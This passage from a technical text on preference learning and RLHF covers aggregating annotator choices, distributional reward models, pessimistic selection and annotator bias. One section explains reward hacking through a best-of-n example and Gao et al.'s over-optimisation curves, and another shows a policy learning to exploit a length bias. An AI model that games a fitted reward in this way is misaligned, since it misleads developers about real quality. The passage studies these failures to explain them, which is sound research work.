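With more than two items, the pooled ranking tends to follow the Borda count, which is an item's average chance of beating the other items. The match is exact when every item has its own free utility and every pair appears equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where they use "hidden context" to mean whatever differs between annotators and is missing from the data.

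The proof takes a few lines with the item weights derived earlier. When no item resembles another, λf(j) equals item j's actual wins minus its expected wins. If every pair appears n times, then

λf(j) + n Σᵢ s(f(j) − f(i)) = actual wins of j + n/2,

where the sum includes i = j. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of f(j) for every item. An item with more wins therefore has a higher utility, and the number of wins is proportional to the Borda count. With other kernels, or when some pairs appear more often, the order can differ.

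The Borda count can contradict the majority. Suppose that 60% of readers rank three restaurants A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, but B always beats C. B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. The unpenalised fit puts B ahead of A by 0.31 and predicts that B wins 58% of their contests, although A wins 60% of them. If the guide leaves out C, A leads B by 0.41. Whether B is the wrong answer is debatable, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of readers rank A last. But the ranking of A and B should probably not depend on whether the guide includes C.

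Munos and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the population has a large effect. There are three responses and three types of people. The first type strongly prefers the second response to the first, the second type prefers the first to the third just as strongly, and the third type prefers the third to the second just as strongly. Each type is otherwise indifferent. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the first response has the highest fitted reward, so a policy that maximises reward always gives it. The equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%.

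The contrast is weaker in practice, because RLHF also penalises departures from the original model. The fitted rewards are only about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. If β = 0.1 and the original model gives each response equally often, the RLHF policy would give them 45%, 23% and 32% of the time.

### Remedies for mixed annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utility for each response instead of one number. One version of their model predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several utility levels. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response or judge it by different criteria. The developer can then rank responses by a low quantile, which avoids those that a large minority strongly dislikes. In the example with 60% and 40%, the lower quartile is −6 for A's lead over B and −2 for B's lead over A, so this rule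 chooses B.

They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A single utility trained on both sometimes rewarded harmful answers because they were helpful, and using the low quantile reduced this. The method still has to infer the distributions from pooled choices, so it relies on their assumed shape and on overlapping comparisons, and it could not work with A and B alone.

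If the data record who made each choice, the kernel can use that information. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, multiply the kernel on pairs by a kernel k_U on the context of the comparison, which can be the user. The same device works for utilities. With the kernel

(1 + k_U(u, v)) k(x, x'),

where u and v are two readers, the model learns a shared utility plus a personal adjustment for each reader. Readers with similar profiles have similar adjustments, and a new reader with no comparable profile gets the shared utility. If k_U is 1 for the same reader and 0 otherwise, half of the prior variance is shared. The guide can change that share by replacing the 1 with another constant.

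Personal utilities require more comparisons per person, and the developer must store who made each comparison. A restaurant guide can show each reader a different list, but a company that writes one safety policy for everybody also needs a rule for combining the utilities, such as averaging them.

The pooled model is defensible here. It has few settings, and it works best when people share an order, as the designers in *TASTE* seemed to. Average utility also depends on comparing units between people, and choices alone do not justify that comparison. The fitted 2 and 6 are log-odds, so the minority's 6 could mean that they care three times as much, or that they are more careful and click the right button more often. If both groups care equally, A's average lead is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the pooled model picks the right restaurant. Counting choices limits the weight of each person's judgement,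 much as a vote does. A developer who wants to count intensity needs other evidence for it, such as what people would give up to get their preferred option. Chittepu and colleagues ask people which of two preferences is stronger, but this compares preferences within one person and doesn't settle how to compare them between people.

### Optimising the fitted utility

A fitted utility can be accurate on almost every response and still be a poor target for training. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's responses have true utilities drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are of a kind that hardly appears in the training data. Their true utility is −3, but the model scores them 5. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of these responses, so the error lowers held-out accuracy by about two percentage points.

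Now let the chatbot write n responses to each prompt and show the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

| n | Average fitted score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 4.09 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

When n is small, selection mostly finds better responses. As n grows, it becomes almost certain that the n responses include an overrated one, which is then selected. The fitted score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would mistake this over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, for steady progress.

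Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge millions of responses would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights to supply the "gold" scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

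The fitted score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gain in gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β here are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. A penalty on the divergence during reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

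These curves are a useful historical baseline, but their constants are specific to models from 2022. The design also leaves out human error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

More recent measurements show that held-out accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a policy will perform. In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues compared two ways of collecting judgements about which preference is stronger. The method with the higher test accuracy produced a chatbot with a lower win rate. It was more accurate on close calls but less accurate on clear ones, and a large error on a clear case harms a policy more than misordering two similar responses.

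In 2026, Huang and colleagues trained policies against several preference models, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter network. Their combined method reached a peak win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which a language model judges, and clearly beat policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model alone. However, they changed both the training algorithm and the preference model, so the result does not show how much harm came from errors in the reward. Unlike Gao and colleagues' work, neither experiment measured how a true utility changed as optimisation increased.

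Strongly penalising departures from the original model limits the damage. By the formula behind DPO, the overrated responses in the example above make up 10% of the best policy's output at β = 2, 48% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this observation in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy changes the original model's probability of any response by at most a factor of exp(1/β). The original model's responses therefore cover those the new policy will give often, so using the fitted reward directly is enough. In their online setting, the cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In simulations, this method did about as well as more cautious ones.

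The theorem is less reassuring at typical settings. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and it also multiplies the regret bound. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which rules out the kind of systematic error in the example.

### Pessimism

A policy can avoid only responses whose utility is uncertain, rather than staying close to the original model everywhere. Pessimism does this by choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated utility minus a multiple of its error bar.

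Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the policy based on the maximum-likelihood estimate has an expected shortfall above a fixed positive amount, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's shortfall tends to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

A version with three restaurants shows how this can happen. A is truly 1 unit better than B, and C is 1 unit worse than B. The guide has compared A with B many thousands of times, but C with B only once. C had a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it won, the unpenalised estimate puts C infinitely far ahead, and the guide recommends C, which is 2 units worse than A. The expected shortfall is therefore at least 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, however many times the guide compares A with B.

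A penalty makes the utilities finite but may not correct the choice. With λ = 0.1 and no similarity between restaurants, a lucky win puts C 2.12 units ahead of B, while A is 1 unit ahead of B. The Laplace standard deviation is 2.48 for C's lead and almost zero for A's. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −0.36 for C and 1 for A, so the pessimistic guide recommends A. With λ = 1, the plain estimate also chooses A, but by only 0.07 units.

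The calculation measures every lead against B, and the choice of reference matters. Comparisons determine only differences in utility, so the error bar on a single utility partly reflects uncertainty about an arbitrary level. Measuring leads against C instead would make C's lead exactly zero, with no uncertainty. A's estimated lead would be −1.12 with a standard deviation of 2.48, and a pessimistic rule would select C. The reference should be something the data cover well, such as the responses of the current policy.

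Kernels suit this approach because their error bars widen away from the data. In the earlier three-item example, the uncertainty about an item at 10 was almost as large as it was before any comparisons. A lower bound penalises such an item heavily even if its estimated utility is high. A plain reward network returns only one number for each response, with no uncertainty estimate to subtract, so the developer has to add an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer to get one.

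A pessimistic policy would avoid the unusual 1% of responses even if they were excellent. It also tends to preserve the habits of whoever collected the data, since familiar responses have narrow error bars, and it adds a multiplier that has to be tuned. During data collection, the opposite rule makes sense. If the algorithm tries an overrated item, the next comparisons soon correct the estimate, whereas a deployed chatbot may repeat the mistake for months.

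### Errors that the error bars leave out

Both kinds of error bar described earlier assume that the choice model is right. With circular preferences, the Laplace interval shrinks around 50% while the true chance stays at 90%. A pessimistic policy would then treat the tie as well established.

Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell note that under the Bradley-Terry model, the posterior for a player's strength always has a single peak. But a tennis player who beats several of the best and loses to several of the weakest might be a strong player with some bad luck or a weak one with some good luck, and a posterior with two peaks could represent both possibilities. When they inferred the winning-probability curve from the data instead of assuming the logistic one, the posterior for Flavio Cobolli had several peaks, and the model fit the observed matches better. The average strength was roughly the same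 under both curves, so only the description of the uncertainty changed much.

Systematic human error is harder to detect, because a model that predicts people's choices perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Suppose every judge adds 1 unit to the utility of the longer answer without noticing. The fitted utility then includes that unit, and more comparisons only narrow the error bar around the wrong value. Held-out log-loss and calibration would look excellent, since the held-out judges share the bias. A policy trained on this utility would learn to write longer answers.

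*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations do not express a preference at all. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. If such answers were random, they would mostly cancel out, but in the two datasets the paper examines, the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

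These figures show how much the result depends on which judges stay in the data. They do not establish which verdict is correct, because the filter may also remove judges who hold an unusual view or have good reason to find the questions hard. Asking the same question in different words, or giving judges time and tools to check an answer, tests the judgements more directly. Both make each comparison more expensive, and low cost is much of the reason to use comparisons.
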